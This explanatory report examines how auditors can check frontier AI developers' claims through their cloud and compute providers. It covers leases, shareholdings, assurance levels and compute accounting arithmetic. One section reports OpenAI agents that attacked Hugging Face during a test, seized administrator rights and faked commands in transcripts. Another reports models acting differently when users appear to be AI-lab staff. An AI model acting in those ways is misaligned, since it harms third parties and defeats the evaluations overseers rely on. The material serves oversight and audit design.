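# Auditing the cloud and compute providers behind frontier AI

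## Who runs the computers behind frontier AI, and who audits what?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The few companies that make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are the *developers*. Training is the long computation in which a developer adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well. Those numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Inference is running the finished model to respond to a request.

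Training and inference both require data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that the data centres cost so much to build that developers often rent them. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, disclosed about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. A company that owns or operates the data centres and chips is a *compute provider*, whether it sells computing to others or mainly supplies itself.

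An auditor is an independent outsider who uses non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. An auditor invited by Anthropic can read Anthropic's documents and question its staff. But Amazon or SpaceX may hold the records of what ran on the chips and control access to the building where the weights are stored, and they may not have invited an auditor.

### Four hosting arrangements

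In the simplest arrangement, the developer owns the data centre. Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the example of Meta, which provides computing mostly to itself. Anthropic mainly rents, but it is also building its own data centres. It has bought orders for about 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for them in a $3.4 billion deal, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*.

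Google both develops AI and runs a large public cloud. It trains its Gemini models itself, and Google Cloud sells computing to outside customers, including Anthropic. Those customers leave a trail of contracts and invoices, but an auditor can't assume that Google's own researchers leave a comparable one, because that depends on the company's internal bookkeeping. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to escape rules for compute providers by classing its own use as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer.

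xAI started out in Meta's position and now looks more like Google. The rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026 and leases capacity in its Colossus and Colossus II data centres to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25B/month and other things hidden in the S-1*, an online summary of SpaceX's prospectus. For Anthropic this is a leased cluster: a block of linked chips, set aside for one tenant, in somebody else's building. The rent in SpaceX's prospectus was $1.25 billion a month. By October, when Anthropic published its own prospectus, the figure had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. So a direct competitor owns the machines, and the tenancy could end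 not long after an auditor had finished examining it.

Cloud companies also resell developers' models to their own customers. A business can buy access to Anthropic's Claude through its Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, put this channel at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Cloud companies, not Anthropic, therefore bill the customers for roughly half of Anthropic's sales.

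OpenAI also sells through Amazon. ETV Bharat's *Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank Fuel OpenAI's Growth* (2026) describes a service built on OpenAI models for customers of Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models to businesses. But the company that sells a model may not be the one that runs it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) reports that, under terms OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in February 2026, Microsoft's Azure cloud still hosted certain requests that reached OpenAI's models through partners such as Amazon. An auditor of those requests would have needed to examine Microsoft's data centres, even when Amazon billed the customer.

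### Hosts and shareholders in late 2026

Most of these relationships are recent and change quickly. Microsoft's 2019 investment made Azure the only cloud OpenAI could run on, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. By February 2026 OpenAI had Nvidia systems running at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. It had also agreed to take two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. It also has a data-centre project, Stargate, with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. An April 2026 agreement lets OpenAI work with other clouds, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

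Several of these suppliers own part of OpenAI, their customer. Microsoft's stake fell from about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring to 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae. SoftBank held about 13% in November, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, although $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on conditions that OpenAI did not specify.

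Amazon and Google are Anthropic's two large shareholders. *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* (Asianet Newsable) puts their holdings after the listing at 14.7% and 13.7%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%, but it has kept a cap on its ownership in place. Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares at the listing. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) lists them as the chip and memory companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC, plus Google and Microsoft.

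| Developer | Who runs its computers | Suppliers that hold shares in it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave (February 2026); Amazon under contract | Microsoft 24% (September 2026); SoftBank about 13% (November 2026); Amazon, up to $50 billion committed, and Nvidia, $30 billion (February 2026) |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX; Microsoft from November 2026; Nscale from late 2027 | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, both non-voting; smaller purchases by Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others (November 2026) |
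| Google | Google | Same company |
| Meta | Mostly Meta (as of 2024) | Same company |
| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX owns xAI (since February 2026) |

The right-hand column matters to an auditor because the natural way to check a developer's account of its computing is to ask the supplier, which may lose money if the answer reflects badly on the developer. At the listing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $159 billion. Microsoft also has revenue at stake. It took $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales.

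The same cloud companies also have incentives to work against the developers they host, because they compete with them. Anthropic calls these companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" in its prospectus. It also concedes that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). An auditor should probably treat the cloud companies' records as evidence from an interested party, though this is no reason to suspect any of them of distorting those records.

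### Who controls each layer

A data centre has several layers: a building with a power supply, the chips, the cluster software that assigns chips to jobs and logs how they run, and the model itself. Control over these layers divides roughly as follows.

| Layer | Developer owns the data centre | Developer and cloud are one company | Developer leases a cluster | Cloud company resells the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
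| Building and power | Developer | The shared company | Compute provider or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord |
| Chips | Developer | The shared company | Compute provider or a separate lessor | Cloud company |
| Cluster software | Developer | The shared company | Split between provider and developer | Cloud company |
| Model | Developer | The shared company | Developer | Developer makes it; cloud company serves it |

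The leased cluster is the hardest case, because the term "compute provider" can cover a chain of firms. Anthropic has a contract with the cloud company Lambda for a site in Nueces County, Texas. A third company, Hut 8, is developing the site, and Nvidia makes the chips, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*. Lambda has not secured the building, and Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end most of the contract if Lambda fails to obtain the lease in time. Hut 8 said in July that it had signed a 15-year lease worth $19.6 billion with a client it described only as investment-grade, according to Insider.gr's *Deal 35 δισ. δολαρίων για Anthropic και Lambda*. If that lease covers the Texas site, an auditor who wanted to inspect its physical security would first have to find out who controls the building.

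The chips in a data center can have a separate owner. Anthropic has five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, with rent of about $161.2 billion, for capacity built on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. It has also agreed to buy hardware from AMD. A statement such as "our models run on TPUs" therefore doesn't establish who owns the chips or who has physical access to them.

Electricity use gives an auditor a rough outside sign of how hard a site is working. At the Monarch campus in West Virginia, where the cloud company Nscale is to supply Anthropic with 460 megawatts from the end of 2027, gas plants on the campus will generate the electricity and the site will stay off the grid, so no public utility would hold a second set of meter readings. ITPro's *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* adds that Microsoft, which is also one of Anthropic's cloud suppliers,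 has booked 1.35 gigawatts there. Anthropic promised in February to pay for the grid upgrades that its data centres need, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says the company is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

Under a lease, the provider and the developer each know part of what happens in the cluster software. Heim and colleagues say that a provider has, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. With these, it can probably estimate how much computing a job used and whether the job was large-scale training. It cannot confirm details such as what data went into the training or whether a particular safety test ran unless it can see the customer's code and data. The developer knows these details but can describe them favourably. Confidential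 computing, which hides data from a machine's operator while the chips process it, may one day let a developer prove such details without exposing the rest of its code and data.

### What an audit covers that an evaluation does not

In a model evaluation, the evaluator gives the model tasks, scores the results and reports what the model can do or tends to do. An audit is broader, although people often use the word for any outside test of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can give.

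Brundage and colleagues argue for the wider scope because risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together, and because a model can do harm even if the developer never releases it. They use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole company. For example, if a model refuses every dangerous request in testing but a contractor could copy its weights from a server, the evaluation is accurate but the company is still unsafe. They therefore want auditors to see how a developer allocates its computing, along with model internals, governance records and staff.

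Evaluations are also less reliable if models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be. The non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity, and found that their behaviour changed. The models tended to be more cautious with users who appeared to work at AI laboratories. The effects were small on average, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, but they are a reason to want evidence that doesn't come from talking to the model.

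Nobody has yet settled what a rigorous audit must contain. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams, partly so that they could verify an industry-wide slowdown. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents alone would be useless to auditors and that they need access to people above all. To verify a slowdown, they would also need access to people outside the AI companies. Whether Anthropic has slowed its training depends partly on what chips at Amazon, Google and SpaceX were doing, and working inside Anthropic would not by itself give an evaluator access to data centers such as Colossus.

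### Three routes to a supplier

An auditor can reach a compute provider by consent in a contract, by relying on another auditor's report, or through legal power.

Outside assessors currently gain access to AI developers with the developers' consent. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who share non-public information typically do so under bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Such a contract binds the developer and the auditor but not a cloud provider such as Amazon, which would have to agree to an audit separately, most naturally in its own contract with the developer. Anthropic, for example, cannot leave its contract with Google before July 2033, or its contract with Amazon before April 2036, unless the supplier commits a material breach and fails to repair it. If either contract lacks an audit right, Anthropic may have little leverage to add one before then.

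A developer's auditor can rely on another auditor's report instead of visiting the compute provider. The provider hires an auditor to examine its controls and gives the resulting service-organisation report to its customers and their auditors. One examination can serve many customers, so a cloud company would understandably prefer it to separate inspections. However, the developer's auditor gets answers only to the questions the other auditor asked.

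A statute can oblige a compute provider to keep records, hand them over or admit an inspector, even if the provider doesn't agree. Heim and colleagues argue for legal duties on compute providers, which they compare with those on airlines and banks. Airlines must keep records on passengers and check their identities, and banks must do much the same for customers to prevent money laundering. Companies usually owe duties like these to the state, so a private auditor benefits only if the law gives private auditors the same rights or the responsible authority shares what it learns.

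## Which audit findings depend on the compute provider?

An auditor needs a compute provider's cooperation only where the developer's own evidence isn't enough. How much that evidence can establish depends on the claim. A developer may want an auditor to confirm that thieves can't steal its model weights, that it hasn't secretly run a large training job, that the public uses the same model the auditor tested, or that an incident happened as the developer described it.

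### Who holds the evidence

A developer can show an auditor most of its own defences against the theft of model weights. In its log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it planned in October 2024. Employees would need a physical security key, a stated reason and another employee's approval to get temporary access to the weights. An auditor inside Anthropic could test all of these controls. But the weights are also on Amazon's and Google's machines whenever Claude answers requests there. Amazon can know who entered the server hall, who replaced which part and which of its administrators can access the software that Anthropic's software runs on. Anthropic may be able to show an auditor only what Amazon has promised about these things.

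A developer trying to show that it has no secret training run can hand over its job logs and its records of how it divided computing among teams. An auditor can use these to check what ran on the chips the developer listed, but not whether the list is complete. A developer that wanted to hide a run would leave the chips it used off the list. The provider's invoices and hardware data separately show how many chips the developer rented and for how long. Comparing this data with the developer's records is the core of compute accounting, which reconciles all available chip time with declared uses. The comparison only works if the auditor reaches every supplier, since Amazon, for example, can't report what Anthropic ran at SpaceX.

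The auditor can often check without the provider's help that the tested model is the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures, where the auditor characterises how the audited copy responds and looks for the same pattern in the public service. This gets harder when behaviour depends on more than the weights, because a developer can change the filters, the hidden instructions or the rules that send requests to different models, sometimes only for certain users or at certain times of day. When a cloud company serves the model to its own customers, it may hold the only full record of what its machines loaded between the auditor's tests. A signature test doesn't work for a model that the developer runs only internally, because there is no public service to compare it with.

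After an incident, the developer has the transcripts, the internal messages and the staff who were there. The compute provider may have network and machine logs that neither the developer nor an intruder who controls the developer's systems can edit.

The table assumes that the developer leases a cluster from another company.

| Claim | What the developer can show | What only the provider can show |
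|---|---|---|
| The weights are safe from theft | Its access rules, approval logs and results of break-in tests | Who entered the building, who serviced the machines, what the provider's own administrators can reach |
| No large training run is undeclared | Job logs and allocation records for the chips it lists | An independent count of the chips it rented there, for how long, and how heavily it used them |
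| The audited model is the deployed one | The audited copy, its version history and the settings on its own service | Which version and settings the provider's machines loaded, if the provider serves the model |
| The incident happened as described | Transcripts, internal messages, staff | Network and machine logs from outside the developer's systems |

At Google and Meta, which mostly supply their own computing, neither column of evidence comes from an outsider.

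### What each assurance level asks of the hardware

Brundage and colleagues ask for different amounts of proof about computing hardware depending on the AI Assurance Level (AAL). They give the cost estimates below "with very high uncertainty", and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Length | Evidence about hardware | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
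|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Records of how the company allocated its computing; samples of training and testing logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic proof of where the records came from; continuous monitoring of computing use | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
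| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; signed readouts from the chips of what they are running; destructive tests on sample hardware; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor typically tests one system through the kind of interface customers use, and mostly trusts the company's statements. At AAL-2 the auditor spends months inside the company, repeats some of its internal tests and interviews staff from several departments. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it won't expose an undisclosed training run, because the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the logs they sample are typical of the rest.

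An audit can find that no large training run is undeclared only at AAL-3 or above. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-3 is that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". Even then, the auditor could miss deception that involves collusion between several parties or hardware tampered with before it arrived. Collusion is a serious concern when suppliers own shares in the developer. AAL-4 is meant to withstand this kind of deception. Brundage and colleagues borrow its standard from arms control and think it could one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

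At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors get their access from the company under audit, which can only grant access to what it controls. An AAL-3 auditor has authority to examine "any system, process, or decision". AAL-4 adds short-notice inspections of "physical facilities" but doesn't specify whose. To let auditors inspect a site such as Colossus, Anthropic would need SpaceX's agreement.

Brundage and colleagues say that if a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. If Anthropic were willing to grant access but SpaceX refused, Anthropic would arguably have an adequate justification, and the auditor would still have no evidence. The auditor would then have to decide whether to mark Anthropic down for its compute provider's refusal.

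### Whose logs METR had

The best-documented outside inquiry into a frontier AI incident shows what an auditor can do with the developer's evidence alone. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as the only external investigation of the incident.

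OpenAI supplied both of METR's main sources of data. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised inside a software cache. It contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators could not pull data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could ask for more, and OpenAI agreed several times. METR did not list any cloud company's logs among its main sources.

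OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it ran a broader search and gave them 1,196. To see whether that was enough, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This was a sensible test that would have caught a careless omission, but it could not have caught an agent missing from both the transcripts and the board data, because OpenAI supplied both.

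The records also had problems. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster that ran the cache. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted or edited messages in any way that mattered, but couldn't rule it out. More than 7% of the transcripts contained commands the agents had faked, though all the examples the investigators found were small and easy to spot. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

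If a cloud company hosted that cluster, its network logs could have supplied exact times, stored where the agents probably couldn't write to them. Another outside company, Hugging Face, corroborated one date in the transcripts by reporting that it had cut the agents off on July 13. But a cloud company's logs would have done little to help answer most of METR's questions, such as why the agents joined the attack and whether they tried to hide it, because only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning.

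The terms of the visit also limited the findings. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not cover the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the visit. METR says that, except where the text notes it, nothing else important to the conclusions was removed. OpenAI also published an account of the attack, which METR did not see beforehand and did not set out to confirm. METR therefore answered important questions about the incident but did not verify OpenAI's account of it.

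METR has called for fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations would mostly require more access to the developer.

### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Working out what the developer has promised can be the hard part of auditing protections against weight theft. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under stricter protections called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that one aim was to stop anyone from obtaining the weights illicitly. The company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said that models at this level would be "highly protected" against a list of attackers that included "corporate espionage teams".

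Eight days before it released that model, Anthropic narrowed the promise in a revision it called minor. A revised footnote excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought that Anthropic was breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he reasoned that a developer's weights are no safer than the data centres that hold them, and cloud companies run Claude in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, he argued, its staff could reach the machines and alter the access logs, and a competent team with unlimited physical access could probably extract the weights. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these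 buildings, or entry logs that it could trust. He thought an attempt unlikely, and put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider one worth the risk in the next year at about 6%. But he objected that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams without making an exception for those at its cloud providers.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including cloud environments, but he couldn't discuss particular partners. A colleague instead said that the May revision had put this threat outside the policy. On that reading, people at a cloud company can count as insiders.

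Habryka estimated that such a definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. The colleague doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He later clarified that the attackers he considered Anthropic protected against included cloud employees who could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He also said that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

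An auditor needs evidence about Amazon's controls to verify Anthropic's claim if the policy covers cloud engineers as outsiders. The auditor doesn't need to examine Amazon's staff at all if the policy excludes those engineers as insiders.

Some evidence of that kind exists. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designed Nitro, the system its cloud servers run on, so that no Amazon employee can access customers' data. The commenter added that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting around such protections. An auditor would want to know whether NCC Group had considered an attack like that, whether the review covered the machines that run Claude, and whether Google and Microsoft have anything comparable. Nobody in the thread could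 settle the matter because the details were confidential.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the 2025 wording is no longer in force. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. An auditor who checks a promise about theft should still first ask the developer, in writing, whether it covers the people who run the data center.

### The case for stopping at the developer

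Not every audit needs to involve the compute provider. Amazon's entry logs, for example, are irrelevant to whether a model can help someone write a computer virus. Most near-term audits will also look for mistakes rather than try to rule out fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and they accept that the higher levels aren't worth the money when an audit error would do less harm.

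An auditor may also be able to get more evidence from the developer before turning to the compute provider. Goyal and colleagues ran experiments on three auditing tasks, varying how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries it could make and how much computing it had. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting when a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input. When the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing helped more than deeper access. The results suggest that an auditor who lacks one kind of evidence can sometimes make up for it with another. But the swapping experiment used small models that the researchers had trained, and none of the experiments tested records from a compute provider. Deeper access to a model also can't reveal an undisclosed second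 model.

Auditing compute providers also adds time and expense. An auditor of Anthropic who wanted to check physical security might have to visit sites run by Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and negotiate with each company separately. Auditors are already short of time at the developer itself. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the non-profit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the biology capabilities of the Astra model and received four, although under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. In its six days at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That amount is within the estimated price range of a whole AAL-1 audit. Most auditors would probably learn more from an extra week with the developer than from a week in a data centre.

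Evaluators would also have little leverage over a cloud company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers have "all the bargaining power" over evaluators, and that only legal mandates would change this. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a pledge at the White House that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Amazon and Microsoft, which host much of what OpenAI and Anthropic run, are not among the signatories NPR names.

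A wider audit might also make it less clear who is responsible. Anthropic chose its suppliers, negotiated the contracts and made the promise about its weights. If an auditor divides its findings between Anthropic and Amazon, each company can blame the other for any problem not clearly assigned to either. It may be simpler to hold Anthropic responsible for the whole promise, including getting the evidence from Amazon.

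This is a good argument about who should answer for a failure, but an auditor who holds Anthropic responsible for everything may still need Amazon's records to find out whether the promise is true. If Anthropic can't obtain them, the auditor can report that it was unable to verify the claim, and leave the responsibility with Anthropic. Auditors will seldom have to do this for a capability test or a check that the deployed model matches the audited one. But the developer's own records will never be enough to verify that no supplier's employee could steal the weights, or that no large training run is missing from the list.

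## What can a compute provider's records prove?

A cloud company records its customers' computing to bill them and keep its machines running. These records are fairly reliable evidence of how much hardware a developer had and for how long, but weaker evidence of what the hardware was doing.

### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Lambda, and interviewed six compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect most of what they would need to estimate how much computing a customer used.

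| Record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, billing addresses, log-in locations | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster data | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine data | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
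| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing data is the hardest for a developer to distort, because the provider does the metering. But when a developer leases a whole cluster, the bill shows only that the developer could have used the chips. SpaceX, for example, charges Anthropic a monthly rent that would presumably be the same if the chips sat idle. An auditor would need cluster or machine data to find out whether the chips were in use, and SpaceX may not have all of it if Anthropic runs part of the cluster software. The auditor would also need the provider to explain its meters, because according to Heim and colleagues, no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage.

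The last row of the table explains why a provider can't confirm what a developer trained on or which safety tests it ran. Providers look at customers' data only with permission, to maintain the cluster, or when the law compels them. If a developer says it spent a week testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, its provider could confirm at most that the machines were busy that week. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) describes the same problem for developers, who can't make a verifiable claim about how they trained a model without giving full access to it.

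### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from technical signals whether a job is training, inference or something else. Heim and colleagues expected frontier-scale training in 2024 to stand out because it would keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, move data between machines in recognisable patterns, and exchange little data with the internet.

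Researchers have used this kind of data, from a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre, to build classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would hold in a commercial data centre, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs are more varied. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

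Heim and colleagues wanted providers to ask customers what they planned to run, check the answers automatically and have people investigate the doubtful cases. A developer can try to disguise a job, and Heim and colleagues expected the temptation to grow as frontier models became more profitable.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor against such disguises. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to a GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models run, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures the current in a cable from the outside. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, here idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five different disguises. In continuous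 use, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are impressive results for a sensor that doesn't need the operator's cooperation, but false alarms could be a problem in a large data centre. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to establish a rate. If that rate held, though, and every chip in a cluster of 100,000 had its own monitor, the auditor would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

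Kimpson's monitor treated all training as prohibited, but a frontier developer is normally allowed to train models, so an auditor would also have to distinguish declared training from undeclared training. The method looks more useful for a site that a developer says it uses only to serve customers. Even there, the auditor would have to supervise the recording of permitted work, because a corrupt recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

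### Compute accounting, step by step

An auditor can learn something from the quantity of computing without identifying any job. Compute accounting, the comparison of available chip time with declared uses, could go like this:

1. List every chip the developer could use during the period, by type, at every supplier and in its own data centres.
2. Multiply the number of chips by the hours they were available, which gives the total chip-hours.
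3. Subtract the chip-hours of every job the developer declared, and of chips that were idle or broken.
4. Convert what remains into operations, the single additions and multiplications that regulators use to measure the size of a training run.
5. Ask the developer to explain the remainder, and check the explanation against other evidence.

Converting chip time into operations requires an estimate of how hard the chips worked. If nobody measured this, the auditor can multiply the chips' peak speed by the time and by an assumed utilisation, which is the average share of peak speed that the chips reached. Heim and colleagues call the result a theoretical estimate. An empirical estimate uses measurements instead, such as the number of instructions executed, which counters inside the chips record. Power consumption also helps, since a working chip draws much more power than an idle one, but it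 doesn't rise in proportion to the work.

Suppose that a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and that the chips average 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the chips perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

Suppose that the developer's logs explain 95% of this. The other 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or what 5,000 of the chips would do in 90 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer could therefore account for all but 5% of the operations and still have trained an undeclared model above that threshold.

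The missing 5% could be thousands of small experiments, crashed jobs or errors in the logs, so it doesn't show that such a model exists. An honest auditor would report it as an upper limit on the size of any undeclared run. Here, the auditor could say that no undeclared run on the listed chips exceeded 1.6 × 10^25 operations, but couldn't rule out a smaller one. To rule out a run of 10^25, the auditor would have to account for about 97% of the computing. For a developer with a million such chips, the figure would be 99.7%, so a threshold set as a fixed number of operations gets harder to check as developers acquire more chips.

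A small error in the utilisation figure can ruin the calculation. If the true average was 35% instead of 40%, the total falls by 3.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. An auditor who compared two totals in operations that rest on separate guesses about utilisation could create a large gap or hide one. It is safer to reconcile chip-hours, which providers meter, and convert only the remainder to operations. In the example, the developer still has to explain 10.8 million of the 216 million chip-hours.

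The auditor also has to decide what peak speed to assume for each chip. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Their figures imply a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. If the auditor assumed a peak of 10^15 instead, the estimate for the same run would be about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities like these could become loopholes in laws that use thresholds, and proposes seven principles for accounting standards. An auditor should at least fix the rates for converting chip time into operations before seeing the developer's numbers.

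Errors in the list of chips are worse than errors in the arithmetic, because a chip missing from the list leaves no gap in the records. A site visit helps only if the inspector does more than read labels. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included staging an inspection with servers that didn't work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that inspectors should check that the equipment runs and that the people showing them around are who they claim to be.

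### From totals to declared uses

Avellar and Grunewald also turn the arithmetic into a regular procedure, which they call a compute provisioning audit. They designed it for US export controls, in case the government ever limits how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. It has four steps:

1. The cloud company compiles its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, with data on utilisation or power where it has them.
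2. It calculates each customer's operations from peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and number of chips, as in the example above.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the sum against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year it sends the totals and the supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls, or to an accredited auditor.

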